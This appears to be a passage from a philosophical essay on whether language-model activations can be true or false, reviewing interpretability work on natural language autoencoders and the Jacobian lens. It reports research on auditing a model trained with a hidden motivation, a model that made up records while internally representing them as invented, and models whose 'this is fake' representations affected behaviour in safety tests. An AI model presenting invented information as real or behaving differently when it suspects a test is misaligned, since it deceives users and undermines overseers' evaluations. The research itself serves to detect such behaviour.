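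The evidence is better when researchers know what a model should represent because they trained it in. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation and asked an automated auditor to find it. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with descriptions from natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

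In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model encodes but does not report when asked. They used Qwen3-8B and texts for which they knew the author's age group, the author's native language or the period of writing. They asked the model for these facts in 32 different wordings, giving it either the text or descriptions of a few of its own activations from reading that text. With almost every wording, the model was more accurate with the descriptions. The activations therefore seem to carry information that the model does not use when it answers directly. That alone doesn't make the activations beliefs, since information can be present, as in the tracks in the snow, without guiding what the model does.

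Another of their tests comes closer to showing a conflict between a true state and a false output. Bazzani and Mossing gave the model clerical tasks that it could not complete because information was missing, and kept the cases in which it made up that information without saying so. Some descriptions of activations over the made-up text used phrases such as "mock license records". For honest transcripts, only about 1% of descriptions suggested that the model had made something up. If the descriptions are right, part of the network correctly represented the records as invented while the model presented them as real. However, results varied widely between training runs, and the verbaliser might have inferred on its own that the records were invented.

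### Identifying a state without describing it truly

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that the description picks out the right activation. In their example, a state is described both as responding to apologetic words such as "unfortunately" and as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The claim about words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Suppose we replace the claim about bad news with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The reconstruction score will depend on how far the new words move the reconstructed activation, not on whether the new claim is true. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to find him, which doesn't establish what he did that night.

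Because the text determines the activation, quoting "The city of Paris is in Australia." could largely identify the activation at the full stop without showing whether the network represents the statement as false. Bazzani and Mossing found that quotation can score well. They trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of a text, with no description, and it explained 0.64 of the variance. One of their full systems, which often copied phrases from the text, explained about 0.8.

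Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the difference between identifying an activation and describing it truly. He reconstructed an activation from a verbaliser's description, measured how close it was to the original activation, and did the same with descriptions of activations from other conversations. The original description came closer in all 320 comparisons. He then compared the original description with versions in which another model had changed a single claim, such as "trademark" to "copyright". The original came closer only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations, the 95% confidence interval ran from 47% to 73%, so the result could be due to chance.

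Changing one claim in a description increased the angle between the reconstructed and original activations by 0.06 degrees on average. Lightly rewording the description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees, and using a description from another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. So the reconstructor was more sensitive to how a description was worded than to whether one of its claims was false.

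This supports Šekrst and Geld's argument well, but it has limits. Denamganaï assumed that the verbaliser's own descriptions were true, but verbalisers invent details. If a description had said "trademark" when the conversation was about copyright, the changed version would have been true. An activation may also contain no information about such a detail, and then no description of it could do better. He also tested only claims about the conversation, whereas Šekrst and Geld are mainly concerned with claims about what a state does.

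Šekrst and Geld find further support in an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who removed single claims about the input from descriptions. Removing true claims increased the reconstruction error more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text increased it more than removing unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to show that reconstruction rewards closeness to the text, and that removing true claims has a larger effect because they are usually the closest. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training, although it should have fallen if the score penalised falsehood effectively.

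Training can reward true claims directly. When Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that another model could verify, the verbaliser made fewer false ones. But using this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, since a vague claim is less likely to be wrong, so they used it only briefly at the end. The reward covers claims about the text and its likely continuation, so it doesn't test what a description says about the model's beliefs or plans.

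### Changing the rabbit to a mouse

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from experiments that change a description and then observe the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the model's activations at the end of this line, before it had written anything, mentioned a rabbit several times. Without intervention, the model ended the second line with "rabbit".

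The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version and took the difference, Δ = AR(*z*<sub>edited</sub>) − AR(*z*<sub>original</sub>). Finally, they added this difference to the model's real activation at the end of the line:

*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number *α* sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The method worked about half the time. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the change did not always give the model a coherent new plan.

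Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" led the model to produce a line about a mouse, so the English meaning of the new word predicted what the model would do. There would be no reason to expect this if the verbaliser and reconstructor had merely been using "rabbit" as a code for some unrelated direction. At least this part of the description therefore conveys something about the activation, besides identifying it for the reconstructor.

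Šekrst and Geld accept the result but say it supports their argument. The evidence that the state affects the rhyme came from changing the activation and observing the output, the kind of test they recommend, and not from the reconstruction score. They are right about the score. But the experiment also shows that a description can pass such a test, so natural language autoencoders can produce sentences that are true of activations, even though their training doesn't guarantee it.

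The experiment doesn't show that the state is a plan, because the added direction might only make "mouse" more likely, wherever the line ends. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a description to say that even numbers would be penalised rather than rewarded, and the model's choices changed. They take this as a change in what the model believes about the rewards. Šekrst and Geld reply that it could equally be a change in how the model represents its instructions, or just a tendency to choose other numbers.

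Šekrst and Geld suggest checking each such claim by editing it. If the edit doesn't change the reconstructed activation, the score doesn't support the claim. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can use the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activation and see whether the model's behavior matches the edited claim. For the Paris sentence, they could change "the model takes this to be false" to "the model takes this to be true". If the claim is about more than the next word, the model should also become more likely to treat July in Paris as a winter month.

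### Words that a state is ready to produce

Another method looks for words without training a second model to write descriptions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked which words an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. They measured how small changes to the activations in a given layer affect the model's final layer, and averaged the effects over a thousand prompts. This gives a table of numbers *J* for that layer, which they call the Jacobian lens. Applied to a single activation *h*, the lens gives every token a score:

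lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

*W* is the model's own rule for turning its final activation into token scores, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

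These lists are not propositions. If "France" and "wrong" scored highly after "The city of Paris is in Australia.", we might guess that the network represents the statement as wrong and Paris as being in France, but the lens does not show how the words fit together. The lens also covers only concepts the model can express in one token.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the model also uses these representations when it doesn't put them into words. When the researchers suppressed the representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning that it didn't write out. The words "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lists during safety tests, and removing those representations could lead the model to behave maliciously. These results are stronger evidence than the natural language autoencoders alone that something like "this is not real" affects what Claude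 does in tests, but they don't distinguish "this is a test" from "this is a story".

The results could also support a revised version of Hobbes's view, in which a state is true or false only if it is ready to be put into words. In one experiment, training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted also improved its behaviour when it wasn't interrupted, so silent reasoning in these models seems closely tied to what they could say. But most of the model's internal features lie outside the set that the lens finds, and a network that plays Othello has no words for its states. Anyone who defends the revised view would need to explain why these other states can't be true or false.

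### Do the sentences bring truth with them?

A follower of Hobbes can make the stronger objection that wherever we find something true or false in these experiments, we also find a sentence that came from human language. People wrote the labels for truth probes. They also wrote the text from which Claude learned to write summaries, and the verbaliser learned its English from those summaries. Without the verbaliser there are only numbers, with causes and effects. A geologist can use the layers in a rock to write a true or false account of an ancient flood, but the rock itself is neither true nor false. Perhaps an activation is like the rock, and only a description of it can be true or false.

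To answer the objection, we need a difference between the activation and the rock. Descartes might reply that an English and a German verbaliser could describe the same activation in different words, but this isn't enough, because the geologist could also describe the rock in German.

An activation affects what the system does whether or not anybody describes it. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and descriptions of its activations suggested that it took the user to be a native Russian speaker. It still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the prompt's mention of vodka to champagne. In five such conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions named that language well before the model began to write in it. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which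 someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original languages.

The model answered in Russian before anyone translated its activations. If one of its states represented an English speaker as a native Russian speaker, that state was already wrong when the model answered, and the mistake helps explain the answer. The later translation only describes that mistake. The layers in the rock, by contrast, don't guide how the rock responds to floods, so misleading layers don't cause any error in its behaviour.

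The English words come from the verbaliser, but the activations largely determine which words it uses. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this by doing arithmetic with activations from four models. For example, taking the activation for "France", subtracting the one for "Paris" and adding the one for "Rome" should give "Italy". The verbaliser had learned to describe only single activations, but its descriptions of these combinations named the expected word in 80% to 87% of cases when the activations came from the words' own positions. They almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Even where the added word's activation never led to the expected word by itself, the combination did so in 77% to 82% of cases.

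### When several descriptions fit

The Hobbesian can accept all this and still point out that several sentences may fit the same activation. Denamganaï treats truth here as a many-to-many relation, in which one description can be true of many activations and one activation can have many true descriptions. Some of an activation's true descriptions are paraphrases of each other, while others, such as "the model is processing text", convey almost no information.

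As in Davidson's comparison with temperature scales, descriptions that are compatible with one another do no harm to the idea that the state has a truth condition. The problem comes from descriptions that would make the state true under different conditions. The state behind the Russian answer might represent any of these:

- The user's first language is Russian.
- Somebody translated this prompt from Russian.
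- The answer that follows is in Russian.

For a prompt that an English speaker wrote in English, the first two are false and the third is true, because the model then answered in Russian. All three could lead to the same answer, and in the faulty training data the second and third would always have been true together. If the activation doesn't favour one of the three, whoever chooses the sentence decides whether the state was mistaken, and the Hobbesian is right about this case.

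An experiment can sometimes rule out candidates. Šekrst and Geld discuss a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature that seemed to represent Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". If that feature responds to Dallas, Houston and El Paso alike, it might represent Texas or just that group of cities. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This favours Texas, because a group of cities has no capital. The evidence is indirect, since the features belong to a simplified copy of the model, but the researchers observed the effect in the original.

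Researchers could test the Russian case the same way, by strengthening the state and asking the model to guess where the user grew up. If it named Russia while still answering in English, the state would represent something about the user and not just the language of the answer. To distinguish "the user is Russian" from "this is a translation", they could ask the model whether the prompt seemed translated.

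Such tests may not always leave a single candidate. Bazzani and Mossing mention research where several methods for reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the conversation at predicting how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. A related difficulty with the Jacobian lens is that many different combinations of words can add up to the same activation, because a model has more tokens than its activations have dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues prefer combinations of only a few words, but they admit that the exact limit is somewhat arbitrary.

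How much the choice between the remaining descriptions matters depends on whether they disagree about the case at hand. After "The city of Paris is in Australia.", a state might represent that the statement is false or that Paris is not in Australia. These contents have different truth conditions, but both are true, so the state is right either way. The state might instead represent only that the wording is unusual, which is another property that truth probes might be detecting. It would still be right, but about the text and not about Paris. The choice between these descriptions would change whether the state was right only if the sentence were different, such as a true sentence with unusual wording.
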